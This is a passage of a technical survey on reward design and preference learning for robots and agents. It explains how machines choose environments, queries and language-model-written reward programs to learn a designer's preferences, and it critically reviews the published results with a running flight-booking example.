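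The machine can't try every environment, so it scores 64 candidates drawn at random. It has to find the best trajectory for each particle in each candidate environment, which makes 32,000 planning problems for one question. On their computer, He and Dragan could plan about 2.6 trajectories a second one at a time, or 158 a second in batches of 500. Proposing an environment took about 4 minutes with batching and would have taken about three and a half hours without it. Batching depended on a simulator in which both the car's motion and the reward were differentiable, which isn't available for many planning problems. Discrete queries need much less computation for planning because they reuse stored trajectories.

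### When the designer adds a feature

A failure may show the designer that the assistant doesn't measure something she cares about. If it records only prices and the number of stops, she can't penalise overnight travel until somebody adds a feature for it. The rewards she gave earlier will then have two weights, but the belief will be over rewards with three.

He and Dragan handle this by going back over all her answers. The machine measures the new feature on the behaviour that each old reward produced, then computes the belief again from the beginning:

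$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}_{1:n}, M_{1:n}) \propto P(w) \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\exp(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde{\phi}_i)}{Z_i(w)}.$$

Here $\tilde{\phi}_i$ lists the feature values of the behaviour from the $i$-th answer, now including the new feature, and $Z_i(w)$ is the sum over the rewards the designer could have written instead.

The machine can then learn something new from an old answer. The designer's first reward selected the 7-dollar flight, and the machine now finds that this flight was overnight. If her true reward subtracts 1 for each dollar of price and 5 for a stop, an overnight penalty above 6 would have made the 8-dollar flight better, so the machine infers that her penalty is probably lower.

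That inference can be wrong because the sum $Z_i(w)$ includes rewards that use the new feature, as though the designer could have used it from the start. Using only price and stops, she could have selected the 8-dollar flight only with a strange reward, such as one that favours high prices. A designer with a penalty of 8 might have settled for the 7-dollar flight for lack of a better option, and the machine would infer that she doesn't mind overnight flights that much. Restricting each sum to the features available at the time would avoid the error. He and Dragan report no experiment with added features.

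The selection step can also miss environments that would reveal a missing feature. It looks for environments where the possible rewards disagree, and all those rewards are built from the existing features. If the assistant doesn't record overnight travel, two nonstop flights at 8 and 10 dollars appear to differ only in price. Every plausible reward picks the cheaper one, so the list scores close to zero and is unlikely to be shown. The designer may still discover a missing feature, but only in an environment that the machine picked for some other reason.

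### Tests in a driving simulator

He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car that has to merge into the leftmost of three lanes. Two other cars drive at constant speed, and two traffic cones stand on the road. The reward is a weighted sum of six features, which measure speed, control effort, position relative to the target lane, and closeness to other cars, to obstacles and to the edges of the road. They varied the positions of the cars and cones to create about 274,000 environments for development and 91,000 for deployment. In the deployment environments, the other cars started within a narrower range around the merging car.

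In the first experiment, a program with a fixed true reward stood in for the designer for nine rounds. The researchers compared choosing environments by information gain with choosing them at random and choosing the hardest first, judging difficulty by how close the cars and cones were to the merging car. They measured regret in 500 deployment environments. Some traffic situations offer more reward than others, so they divided each regret by the gap between the best and worst rewards possible in that environment.

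Choosing by information gain led to lower regret than either alternative, with both joint and independent design. Planning with the average of the belief also worked better than planning with the latest proxy. He and Dragan report that these differences are statistically significant (p < 0.05) across six random starting environments, although they give five random seeds in their appendix. All the runs shared one true reward, so they are better evidence of robustness to the starting point than of how the method would do with other preferences.

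Unlike in Mindermann and colleagues' experiments, the machine had the wrong $\beta$. It assumed a value of 1, while the simulated designer's value was 0.1 divided by the number of environments. The machine therefore overestimated the designer's reliability by a factor of at least ten, yet the method still performed better in the comparison. This is encouraging, but the simulated designer was a program that made the kind of errors the model assumes.

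To see why the chosen environments helped, the researchers also divided the regret that the current belief would cause in the next environment by its average regret across the deployment set. This ratio was highest for the environments chosen by information gain, even though the method never looks for failures directly. Crowded roads were less useful because earlier rewards already handled them, and the hardest-first rule tended to propose similar scenes repeatedly. Information gain chose, for example, a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward led to a crash.

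In the second experiment, 14 robotics experts from the researchers' institution wrote the rewards. They had 10 minutes to get used to the features, then completed four rounds of design over Zoom, with the same three ways of choosing environments and three random seeds. The order of the methods varied to balance practice effects.

Nobody knew the experts' true rewards, so the researchers couldn't compute regret. They counted violations of seven rules instead:

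- driving too fast
- driving too slowly
- braking, accelerating or steering uncomfortably hard
- hitting another car
- hitting an obstacle
- leaving the road
- entering the wrong lane during the merge

The rewards written with information gain caused the fewest violations on average in the deployment environments. The experts also watched the behaviour their rewards produced in each proposed environment and rated it from 1 to 7. By these ratings, information gain was better than the hardest-first rule at finding environments where the current reward failed. He and Dragan plot both results but report no significance test for either. The study shows that people can answer environment queries and that their results agree in direction with the simulation. The size of the benefit remains uncertain because the study had only 14 colleagues and four rounds.

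### Failures that break no rule

The researchers could count rule violations, so the machine could have used that count to choose environments. Companies commonly test robots this way, and it would have taken less computation than tracking a belief. He and Dragan object that rules catch only the failures somebody has already thought of. In several of the environments that their experts rated as the worst failures, the car broke none of the seven rules. It narrowly missed a collision in three of the examples they show, and the rules don't catch tailgating either.

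Some violations are also correct. A driver who comes upon an accident should brake hard even though it is uncomfortable, and a search for high violation counts would keep returning such scenes. A near miss is more useful to the machine because the designer must decide how much distance she would trade for speed.

The examples make this argument plausible, but He and Dragan didn't compare their method with violation counting. A company with a good set of rules might reasonably use both methods, since a crash is worth finding even if it reveals little about the trade-offs.

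Their method also needs a simulator, or a learned model of the world, that can show what the car would do under any reward. The development environments have to cover what the car will meet later, as they did in the experiment because the deployment scenes came from a narrower range of positions. He and Dragan warn that if deployment differs drastically from development, the robot may fail in ways that nobody anticipated. For example, a simulator without lava can't show how the robot would behave around it. They describe realistic collections of environments as an open problem, and they don't guarantee that the method will find the failures that do exist in the collection.

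### How many environments are enough

Amin and Singh show in theory that a machine that controls every transition in its environments can learn the rewards of $d$ states to within $\epsilon$ after a number of environments that grows only with $\log(d/\epsilon)$. Their result assumes that a person demonstrates the best behaviour without mistakes, which is stronger evidence than a proxy reward.

Their procedure first finds the best and worst states. The machine builds an environment in which the states form pairs, and in each pair the person can stay put or move to the other state. Her behaviour shows which state of each pair she prefers, so each round halves the number of candidates. In each remaining state, the machine then lets her choose between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and the best with probability $1 - \alpha$. The machine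 adjusts $\alpha$ until she is indifferent, which fixes that state's reward relative to those of the best and worst states. With 100 states, it needs seven environments to find the best, seven to find the worst, and six more to estimate the other rewards to within 1% of the range between worst and best.

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) consider a person who faces many tasks. Her reward in each is the sum of a known part, such as parking the car, and an unknown part that never changes, such as consideration for other drivers. If the machine may choose the tasks, it can learn the unknown part to within $\epsilon$ from $O(\log(1/\epsilon))$ demonstrations, regardless of the number of states. In every state, it lets her choose between staying and leaving for a reference state with a reward of zero. It then shifts the known part of the reward up or down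 until her choice changes. Each demonstration shows her choice in every state, so if the unknown rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations are enough to learn them all to within 0.01.

The picture changes when the machine has to take tasks as they come. It proposes a way of acting, and the person steps in with a demonstration only if the proposal falls short of the best by more than $\epsilon$. The method of Amin and colleagues keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, that contains all the weights still possible, and acts on the weights at its centre. Each mistake rules out everything on one side of a cut through the centre, and the machine fits the smallest ellipsoid around what is left. They prove that the number of mistakes is at most

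$$2d(d+1)\,\ln\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\epsilon} = O\big(d^2 \log(d/\epsilon)\big),$$

where $d$ is the number of weights. With 20 weights and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this comes to about 4,400.

In the worst case, any method makes at least on the order of $d \log(1/\epsilon)$ mistakes. An opponent could set tasks that each involve a single weight, so that the machine learns about only one at a time, while a machine that picks its own tasks can learn about all the weights together. This difference is the clearest argument for letting the machine choose, but such free choice is an ideal, since no engineer can connect any traffic situation to any other at will.

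A limit on mistakes doesn't guarantee that the machine will learn the true reward. If the same task comes up every day, the machine can get it right after one demonstration and learn nothing more. It may still make a mistake in an unfamiliar task. Environment queries are meant to expose that mistake before deployment.

For the realistic case of a fixed collection of environments, Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule that picks the environment with the largest guaranteed reduction in the volume of possible rewards. They prove that the rule comes within $\epsilon$ of the best result achievable with $n$ environments if it can use $n$ times a logarithmic factor. The guarantee depends on error-free demonstrations, which permanently eliminate rewards, so it doesn't carry over to He and Dragan's fallible designer, whose answers only make some rewards less likely.

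Larian and colleagues tested how much the choice of environments can matter when a teacher already knows the true reward. Their program picks environments that together provide every available constraint on the reward weights, then picks feedback within them. In small grid worlds, an average of four to seven environments was enough for the learner to reach zero regret in layouts it had never seen. Randomly chosen feedback with the same budget came from slightly more environments and still left some regret. A machine that is still learning the reward can't select environments and feedback this well, so the result is best treated as a target.

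### Asking for demonstrations instead

A designer who can't write a good reward for a new environment may still be able to show what to do in it. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let a machine choose environments for an expert to act in. They replace information gain with a criterion based on regret:

$$\max_{M} \; \min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{r \sim b}\big[V_r^*(M) - V_r^{\pi}(M)\big].$$

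For each environment $M$, the machine finds the policy $\pi$ with the lowest expected regret under its belief $b$. Regret is the difference between $V_r^*$, the best total reward possible under $r$, and $V_r^{\pi}$, the total reward the policy earns. The machine then chooses the environment where this policy's expected regret is highest, which is where it expects its current estimate to do worst.

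If the overnight penalty is equally likely to be 3 or 0, the three-flight list scores zero because the 7-dollar flight is the right choice either way. The list with nonstop flights at 8 and 10 dollars scores 0.50. If the daytime flight cost 9.50 instead of 10, the score would be 0.75, since the machine would rate the two tickets equally and could lose 1.50 whichever it bought. Information gain also ranks the list with the 9.50 flight slightly above the one with the 10-dollar flight.

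Scoring questions by their effect on decisions makes sense over a collection of environments that includes a list where the penalty matters, though it seemed a mistake when the machine had only the training list. Kleine Buening and colleagues prefer regret to entropy because it doesn't use demonstrations on states that no good policy would visit in any of the environments. It also avoids impossible tasks, because every policy does equally badly on them and regret is therefore close to zero. They prove that if the highest regret score in the collection falls to zero, planning with the average reward under the machine's belief is optimal in every environment in the collection.

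The first test of this approach used a maze with three goals and strips of lava, where the machine could move obstacles between demonstrations. After three mazes, with two demonstrations each from a program acting as the expert, the machine had located all three goals and most of the lava. With a fixed maze it found only the nearest goal, because nothing led the expert to the others. Randomly placed obstacles didn't reveal all the goals either, and some blocked the expert's way completely. In a second maze, random layouts still hadn't revealed every goal after eight rounds.

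The results were less clear in tasks with continuous movement. Kleine Buening and colleagues used a maze and three simulated robots, and tested the learned rewards in new environments with different walls, bodies or gravity. Every method received 50 demonstrations from a trained program. In the table, a score of 0 matches random actions and a score of 100 matches the expert.

| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment |
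|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Carefully choosing environments beat using a single one in all four tasks, but it beat random choice in only two, and standard errors of up to 12 points make those two leads uncertain. For Hopper and HalfCheetah, variety seems to have mattered more than careful selection. Learning a reward wasn't always worthwhile. In the Swimmer task, two methods that imitated the expert without recovering a reusable reward scored 110 and 130, although neither exceeded 34 in the other tasks.

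The computation was also slow. The number of policy training runs grows with the square of the number of rounds, and five rounds took half a day to a day on one machine for the simulated robots. That might be acceptable when demonstrations are hard to collect, but a designer can't wait that long between questions.

In the work of He and Dragan and of Kleine Buening and colleagues, the machine chooses only the environment, and the person does the same task each time. In Tung and colleagues' work, where a delivery robot learned from comparisons of routes, the machine also chooses which two trajectories to compare in that environment.

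## Choosing the question and the environment together

A reward function that counts only price and one that counts only overnight travel made an informative pair on the three-flight list. On a list where the only daytime flight is also the cheapest, both select that flight, so comparing them is uninformative. A machine that chooses the options and the environment together can avoid such combinations. It can also find comparisons that are more informative than any available in the training environment.

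### One set of rewards, several environments

The simplest way to vary both is to ask one question in many environments. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, adapted Mindermann and colleagues' discrete queries to do this. The machine stores the environments it encounters during deployment until it has a batch of five or ten. It then selects one set of five candidate rewards and presents that set in every environment in the batch. For each environment, the designer picks the reward that works best there, regardless of her other choices.

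If $Q$ is the set of candidates and $w_i$ her answer in environment $M_i$, the belief after a batch of $n$ environments is

$$P(r^* \mid w_1, \ldots, w_n) \propto P(r^*) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid r^*, Q, M_i).$$

Each factor is the discrete-query formula, computed from the behaviour that the candidates produce in $M_i$. Liampas applies the factors one at a time, so the belief after the first environment becomes the starting point for the second. The order doesn't affect the final result because the factors are multiplied. After a fixed number of questions, the machine carries its belief over to the next batch.

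Suppose a batch contains the three-flight list and a second list with two nonstop flights, an overnight one for 8 dollars and a daytime one for 12. The machine offers the price-only and overnight-only rewards on both lists. The designer's penalty for flying overnight is 3 dollars. Avoiding the overnight flight costs 2 dollars on the first list, so she picks the overnight-only reward. It costs 4 dollars on the second, so she picks the price-only reward. If she is perfectly reliable, her two answers show that the penalty is between 2 and 4 dollars.

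Liampas also tried asking for a single overall answer per batch, for instance by adding up the true reward that each candidate earned across the environments. The belief then failed to settle on one reward function. Liampas attributes this to the overall answer being ambiguous, since a candidate can be the best in some environments and the worst in others. In the flight batch, for example, with a penalty of 3, both candidates earn a total of −25 over the two lists, so the designer would be equally likely to choose either one.

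But ambiguity alone doesn't explain a complete failure. If the penalty is equally likely to be 1, 3 or 5, two separate answers from a reliable designer identify it, providing 1.58 bits, or 0.79 bits per answer. One overall answer still provides 0.67 bits. He and Dragan's joint design also adds up true reward across environments, and it worked with simulated designers. Part of the problem may be the amount of evidence, since four batches, each with five questions and five environments, yield 100 separate answers but only 20 overall ones.

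### Counting answers instead of questions

Liampas tested the method on a 12 by 12 grid with walls and goals, where a robot collects reward from the features of each cell it crosses. A program that knew the true reward gave the answers. With a single environment, the robot's performance came close to optimal after about 50 questions, but the machine never fully identified the true reward. With batches it did, in all three configurations:

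| Configuration | Environments per batch | Questions per batch | Belief updates needed | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 5 | 5 | 30 | 6 |
| Many batches | 5 | 1 | 15 | 3 |
| Big batches | 10 | 3 | 10 | 1 |

The batch method uses one question instead of 50, but the designer has to answer it ten times. Each belief update needs its own answer, so the number of updates is a better measure of her work than the number of questions. With a single environment, the two numbers are the same. The fair comparison is therefore 50 answers against 30, 15 or 10, a reduction of roughly two to five times. Even this may overstate the batch method's advantage, because she has to look at five behaviours in a new setting each time, while in a single environment she gets to know the map.

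The configurations also suggest that the saving comes from asking about a new environment instead of asking another question in a familiar one. In the basic configuration, the machine asked five questions in each of the first five environments before moving on. In the other two, it asked only one question per environment until it succeeded, and it needed a half or a third as many answers.

These figures come from a single-author preprint, and Liampas's own forum post about the project, *Risk Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, is more cautious. According to the post, the method almost reaches optimal performance after about 30 updates, and big batches need at most 15 to 20 answers. Liampas also used a weaker search for questions than the original work, starting from random weights and improving them by gradient steps, because better methods took too much computation. The single-environment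 runs used the same search, so the comparison is fair, but the figure of 50 questions doesn't show how many the original method needs. Mindermann and colleagues often recovered the true reward completely within 20 questions in one environment, though on different tasks.

In a further experiment, Liampas introduced the features gradually. In each new batch, features that had been zero in all earlier batches could take other values, as when a robot meets an unfamiliar type of terrain. Each of the six batches had two questions and five environments, and performance became optimal after about 40 updates. Liampas takes this as a sign that the method adapts quickly to unforeseen features.

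That reading calls for some caution, because at ten updates per batch the machine had been through only four of the six batches and had not yet encountered the last features. It could still have identified the true reward if it was choosing from a finite list of candidates, as in Mindermann and colleagues' experiments. If the list had only two entries, one with penalties of 5 for a stop and 3 for an overnight flight and the other with penalties of 2 and 0, a question about stops would also settle the overnight penalty, even if no overnight flight had ever appeared. But a real designer's preferences might not be on the list, so she would have to answer questions about each new feature once it appeared.

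Liampas combined the questions with cautious planning because the machine is already in use while it gathers its batches. This caution reduced the reward considerably until the machine's belief about the true reward had stabilized.

### Searching for an environment and a pair of trajectories

CRED, the system Tung and colleagues built for the delivery robot and the robot arm, searches for a new environment and a new pair of trajectories for each question. Each trajectory is the best one under a different candidate reward, so the person comparing them is also choosing between two rewards. Tung and colleagues took the idea of designing environments from Kleine Buening and colleagues, but CRED asks for comparisons instead of demonstrations.

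This makes each answer easier to give but less informative. Larian and colleagues compared types of feedback in a small grid world and found that five demonstrations narrowed down the possible rewards more than five comparisons did. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed them down more, because they can rank any two trajectories, while demonstrations show only the best ones. Comparisons are therefore at a disadvantage when a person will answer only a few, so the machine has to choose them well.

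In a given environment, CRED draws many sets of weights from its belief and keeps a smaller number that differ as much as possible. It measures the difference by the angle between them, because doubling every weight leaves the best trajectory unchanged. It then plans a trajectory with each remaining set and keeps the pair of trajectories with the highest information gain.

An outer search repeats all this for different environments. If $\theta$ describes an environment, such as the wind strength or the positions of objects on a table, the whole problem is

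$$\max_{\theta} \; \max_{\xi_A, \xi_B} \; F(\xi_A, \xi_B; \theta),$$

where $F$ is the information gain from comparing trajectories $\xi_A$ and $\xi_B$ in that environment. Trying a single $\theta$ means planning once for every sampled reward, so the machine can't afford many attempts. It uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores found so far. For any untried environment, the model predicts a score $\mu(\theta)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(\theta)$, and the machine next tries the environment with the highest $\mu(\theta) + \kappa\,\sigma(\theta)$. A larger $\kappa$ sends it to less familiar environments more often.

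The flight example shows why the outer search is necessary. Suppose the sampled rewards have overnight penalties of 3 and 0. On the three-flight list, the 7-dollar flight is best under both rewards, so the machine has no pair of different flights to offer. A discrete query could still compare the 6-dollar and 8-dollar flights by using implausible rewards, but CRED considers only rewards that are still plausible under its belief.

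Now the machine sets the prices of two nonstop flights, one overnight and one in the daytime. If the daytime flight costs 4 dollars more, the overnight flight is best under both rewards and the gain is zero. If it costs 2 dollars more, the best flight differs between the rewards and the gain is 0.30 bits, as before, close to its peak of 0.31 bits at a difference of 1.50 dollars. As the belief narrows, the sampled rewards will more often have the same best trajectory in any one environment, and a machine that can't change the environment will run out of useful pairs.

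### Results with simulated users

Tung and colleagues tested CRED on three tasks: landing a spacecraft, moving a cup of coffee across a cluttered table, and delivering food through a street network. The machine could change the wind, the positions of the objects and the surfaces of the streets. Ten simulated users with very different weights answered the questions. The researchers measured accuracy as the correlation between the true and learned rewards over a wide range of feature values, where 1 is a perfect match.

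CRED's final accuracy was 0.998 for the lander, 0.979 for the tabletop and 0.906 for navigation. It passed 0.95 within 4 questions for the lander and 10 for the tabletop, and took about 16 questions to reach its final accuracy for navigation. A competing method showed the user trajectories planned with the average of the belief, with a quarter of the actions random. Its accuracy levelled off at around 0.6, and it found few informative questions after the eighth. Correlation is more lenient than regret, since a learned reward can rank most behaviour correctly and still put the two best options in the wrong order.

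The researchers then removed one half of the system at a time. Accuracy was lower or rose more slowly in all three tasks when they removed environment design, or when they kept it but planned with only the average reward. They also replaced Bayesian optimisation with random sampling of the same number of environments. CRED beat every variant with randomly sampled environments except the one that used random trajectories in the navigation task.

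An earlier version suggests even more strongly that the two halves depend on each other. Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, trained on one grid map and tested the learned rewards on three others. The complete system lost 0.7% of the available reward on average. Random trajectories in the fixed training map lost 4.4%, and each half alone lost slightly more. On a street map, the complete system lost 0.01% and random trajectories lost 0.3%, while each half alone again lost more than random trajectories. The complete system's advantage was statistically significant only on the grid.

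That pattern makes sense if choosing the question and choosing the environment each remove a limit that the other doesn't. Comparing the best trajectories for different rewards is of little use in an environment where those trajectories are the same. Choosing the environment well doesn't help much either if both trajectories come from the same average reward.

### Six questions per person

In the study with 25 people, each participant answered six questions per task with each of three methods: CRED, random trajectories in random environments, and trajectories planned from the average belief. The table gives the medians. Workload is the NASA-TLX questionnaire score, where lower is better, and ease is a rating from 1 to 7.

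| Method | Tabletop correlation | Navigation correlation | Workload | Ease of choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 | 1.83 | 6.0 |
| Random trajectories and environments | 0.75 | 0.57 | 2.67 | 4.5 |
| Average belief | 0.51 | 0.38 | 2.33 | 5.0 |

All of CRED's advantages in the table were statistically significant except its higher tabletop correlation compared with random trajectories. Tung and colleagues point to a few outliers in both groups and suspect that some participants didn't follow the instructions. People found the average-belief questions easier than the random ones, but the machine learned less from them.

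The researchers told participants to keep the coffee away from electronics and the delivery robot off asphalt, and mentioned that crossing grass might use more energy, so participants weren't expressing their own preferences. The researchers then compared what the machine had learned with weights they had set themselves, in which a stretch of asphalt counted two and a half times as much as the same stretch of grass. Someone who followed the instructions but considered grass harmless would have lowered the score. The navigation results may also be lower because six questions were too few, since simulated users needed about 16.

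People saw all the comparisons as arrows drawn over a simulated scene. The researchers then ran the learned rewards on physical robots, including a four-legged Unitree Go1 that walked over grass and asphalt. The robot runs were a video demonstration, so the measured results cover the learned rewards, not how well the robots performed.

CRED asks for one answer per question, so its question counts can be compared with Liampas's update counts but not with Liampas's question counts. Its main burden is computation, because each question requires searching over environments and solving a planning problem for every sampled reward in each one. On the lander task, solving each problem meant training a policy by reinforcement learning. Tung and colleagues suggest evaluating environments in parallel and using estimates of the information gain that take less computation.

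### Directing questions without changing the scene

A machine can avoid the outer search if it can already identify which features the person has neglected. Merker and colleagues start from demonstrations, in which people tend to attend to some features and neglect others. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may keep it well away from the laptop but pay little attention to its distance from people. The usual approach treats both behaviors as evidence of what the person wants, so the machine starts with a misleading estimate of how much distance from people matters and uses its first questions to correct it.

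Merker and colleagues edit the belief about the weights before asking any questions. They summarise it as a bell-shaped distribution and keep what it says about well-demonstrated features. For neglected features, they discard what the demonstrations suggested and make every weight equally plausible. For features that a language model judges irrelevant to the task, they concentrate the weights near zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so ordinary information gain selects pairs of trajectories that differ in those features.

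In tests with simulated users and a robot arm, the edited belief led to trajectories with 13.0% more reward than the standard method after five questions, and 11.3% more after ten. The benefit depends on correctly identifying which features were neglected. When the machine wrongly classified a well-demonstrated feature as neglected, it discarded good evidence and had to ask for it again.

The machine can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask her to concentrate on it. In a study where 12 people answered ten questions per task, this explanation and the edited belief each improved the learned reward significantly, and they worked better together. Participants also found the questions easier with an explanation. However, the researchers gave the machine the correct diagnosis, so the study didn't test whether the machine could find the neglected features itself.

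In longer simulated runs, the explanations began to make results worse when only one feature had been neglected. A user who attends only to the distance to people never shows how much of that distance she would trade for distance to the laptop. One participant raised the same problem, saying they were unsure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others.

Merker and colleagues draw their pairs from a fixed collection of trajectories in one scene, which works only if the neglected feature varies within that collection. If the flight designer's list had no overnight flights, this method would fail, but CRED could add one.

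## Choosing among reward programs written by a language model

CRED can add an overnight flight to the list only if the assistant already has a feature that records overnight travel. All the questions described so far require someone to list the features first. A language model can instead write the whole reward function as a program and define its own terms. The program can also include conditions, such as an extra penalty for changing planes at three in the morning.

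To build a question, the language model reads a description of the task and the variables the environment provides, then writes several reward programs. The machine trains a policy on each one and records a video of the result. The designer watches the videos and picks the one she likes best, without having to read any code. This is still a discrete query, but its options no longer come from a fixed list of features and weights.

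Among earlier systems, *Text2Reward* lets users watch a trained policy and comment on its faults, and the language model then revises the program, according to *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025). *Eureka* writes many programs and keeps the one whose policy does best on a numerical measure of success. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* that designing this measure may be no simpler than designing the reward. Two other systems use people's choices instead of such a measure.

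### Feeding the best and worst programs back

*ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) introduces in-context preference learning, in which the language model learns only from its prompt. The method runs for five rounds. In each round, the model writes six reward programs that run without errors, and the method trains a policy on each. A person watches videos of the six policies and picks the best, then the worst. The next round's prompt includes the programs behind those two videos as a good and a bad example, with a record of how their terms changed during training. It also includes the winners of earlier rounds and a second language model's summary of how they differ.

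Yu and colleagues measure human effort by the number of times a person compares two videos. In each round, finding the best of six takes five comparisons and finding the worst of the rest takes four, so five rounds of nine comparisons take 45. Choosing among the five winners takes another four, for a total of 49.

In the main experiment, a program that knew the true task score made these choices without error. The competing methods started with no knowledge of the task and trained a neural network to predict reward from simulated comparisons. The table shows the five simulated robot tasks that Yu and colleagues later repeated with people. Higher scores are better, and each score is the best of five runs.

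| Task | Best competing method, 15,000 comparisons | Language model, no feedback | Simulated choices | Human choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.231 | −0.041 | −0.020 | −0.018 |
| Ant | 8.54 | 9.35 | 12.04 | 11.14 |
| Humanoid | 6.16 | 8.31 | 9.23 | 8.39 |
| ShadowHand | 0.32 | 9.48 | 13.23 | 10.74 |
| AllegroHand | 0.28 | 23.88 | 25.03 | 24.13 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that their method reduces human effort at least 30-fold. Most of that reduction comes from the language model's prior knowledge of the tasks, since it beat the competing methods on all five tasks without any feedback. Choosing among the reward programs helped a good deal on Ant and ShadowHand but much less on AllegroHand, where scores varied widely between repeats.

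Five volunteers made the human choices. Yu and colleagues count the volunteers' results as better than no feedback on three of the five tasks. This comparison is uncertain because the human trials used GPT-4o, while the no-feedback scores match those from the earlier GPT-4 experiment. Some of the difference could come from the change of model.

The most persuasive result with human volunteers comes from making a humanoid "jump like a real human", a task with no obvious score. The programs often produced a humanoid that raised one leg and pushed off with the other. In the first round, the volunteer passed over these jumps and picked a humanoid that tried to use both legs but never left the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the humanoid was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before jumping. Of 20 other volunteers, 17 preferred the final jump to the best one produced without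 feedback. However, they compared only one video from each method, so the vote doesn't show how reliably the method would repeat this result.

### Breeding reward programs

*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) keeps a population of programs instead of one good and one bad example. GPT-4 writes 16 programs per generation for seven generations. In each generation, ten people each compare 20 pairs of videos, for a total of 1,400 comparisons. They can declare a tie, and they tick boxes to say which aspects of the behaviour were good or needed work.

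The system turns the comparisons into Elo ratings, the kind used for chess players. Every program starts at 1500. If programs $A$ and $B$ have ratings $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$, the expected score of $A$ against $B$ is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\sigma_B - \sigma_A)/400}}.$$

After a comparison, the rating of $A$ changes by 32 times the difference between its actual score (1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie, 0 for a loss) and $E_A$, so a win against an equally rated opponent adds 16 points. The formula for $E_A$ is the same choice formula as in a discrete query with two options. A gap of 174 rating points corresponds to a difference of one dollar in the flight example with $\beta = 1$.

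To create the next generation, the system chooses highly rated programs more often as parents. Guided by the ticked boxes, GPT-4 then either changes one term of a single parent or combines the best terms of two. The programs evolve in 13 separate groups, with occasional migration between them, so that one early success doesn't take over the population. The system keeps a new program only if its rating is at least its group's average.

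Hazra and colleagues tested this on driving a car, making a humanoid run and opening a door with a robot hand, all in simulation. They compared it with expert-written rewards and with a version of *Eureka* that received human feedback too. They also ran both systems without people, using a hand-written score instead. New evaluators then compared the best policies:

| Policy | Driving | Humanoid | Robot hand |
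|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 | – | – |
| *REvolve*, human feedback | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| *REvolve*, automatic feedback | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| *Eureka*, human feedback | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| *Eureka*, automatic feedback | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert-written reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

The Elo ratings imply that *REvolve* with human feedback would win about 61% of driving comparisons against *Eureka* with human feedback, and 74% against the expert's reward. For the humanoid, it would win only 54% against *Eureka*. Hazra and colleagues ran just two random seeds because of the cost, so the smaller gaps could easily be noise.

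Human feedback also led to higher scores on the hand-written measure, even though the automatic versions used that measure to select programs. This suggests that people supplied something useful beyond a ranking. But they also ticked the boxes, and Hazra and colleagues didn't test choices without comments, so the benefit may come from the comments.

### What happens to the designer's answer

Both systems differ from active inverse reward design mainly in what they do with an answer:

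| | Active inverse reward design | In-context preference learning | *REvolve* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of options | Sampled weights on listed features | New programs from a language model | Programs rewritten from highly rated parents |
| What an answer changes | Probabilities of candidate true rewards | Examples in the prompt | Ratings of programs |
| Next question | The one with the highest estimated information gain | The next six programs | The next generation, plus comparisons with older programs |
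| Final result | A belief to plan with | One program | One program and its policy |

The flight example shows what is lost without a belief. Suppose a language model writes three programs for the original list. The first subtracts the price and selects the 6-dollar flight. The second also subtracts 5 for a stop and selects the 7-dollar flight. The third rejects overnight flights and selects the 8-dollar flight. The designer, whose overnight penalty is 3, picks the 7-dollar flight. As before, this choice gives almost no evidence about the penalty.

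In-context preference learning then asks her for the worse of the remaining two. This is the 6-or-8 question, because the obvious winner is no longer in the comparison. If she names the 6-dollar flight, a machine that applies Bayes' rule to both answers raises the probability of the penalty from 0.50 to 0.85.

However, the language model's prompt includes only the best and worst programs, which differ in the stop penalty. It omits the program that rejected overnight flights because that program came second. The model might still guess that overnight travel matters, but neither example suggests it. If the search ended here, the machine would keep the program that penalises price and stops. On the new list with nonstop flights at 8 and 10 dollars, it would buy the overnight ticket, while a machine planning with the updated belief would buy the daytime one.

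*REvolve* keeps more of the answers it collects, since every surviving program has a rating. But two programs that pick the same flight in training should get the same rating, even if they would pick different flights from the next list. The machine could run all the surviving programs in a new environment and ask the designer about the cases where their choices differ, though Hazra and colleagues didn't try this.

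### The cost of another option

Mindermann and colleagues' machine could plan for its whole pool of proxies in advance, but each new reward program needs its own training run. For the driving task, *REvolve* used 16 GPUs for about 50 hours per generation, or 50 GPU-hours per program, so seven generations would take about two weeks. Volunteers using in-context preference learning had to wait several hours between rounds.

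*ORSO* (2024) reduces the waste by dividing training time among reward programs written by GPT-4. It trains a policy on one program for a while, then chooses the next program using a rule for multi-armed bandit problems, in which a gambler must find the best slot machine while paying for every pull. The rule addresses uncertainty about which program is worth training on, which is separate from uncertainty about the designer's preferences.

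Another solution is to train the policy only once. In *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning* (2025), Clark, Hejna and Sadigh train a four-legged robot's policy to take the reward parameters as an input, much as Hwang and colleagues do for their household robot. A language model proposes several settings, a person ranks the resulting movements, and the system uses the rankings to adjust the parameters. However, the language model can only set parameters that already exist, so it can't add a reward term that the engineers forgot.

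### Using the chosen program elsewhere

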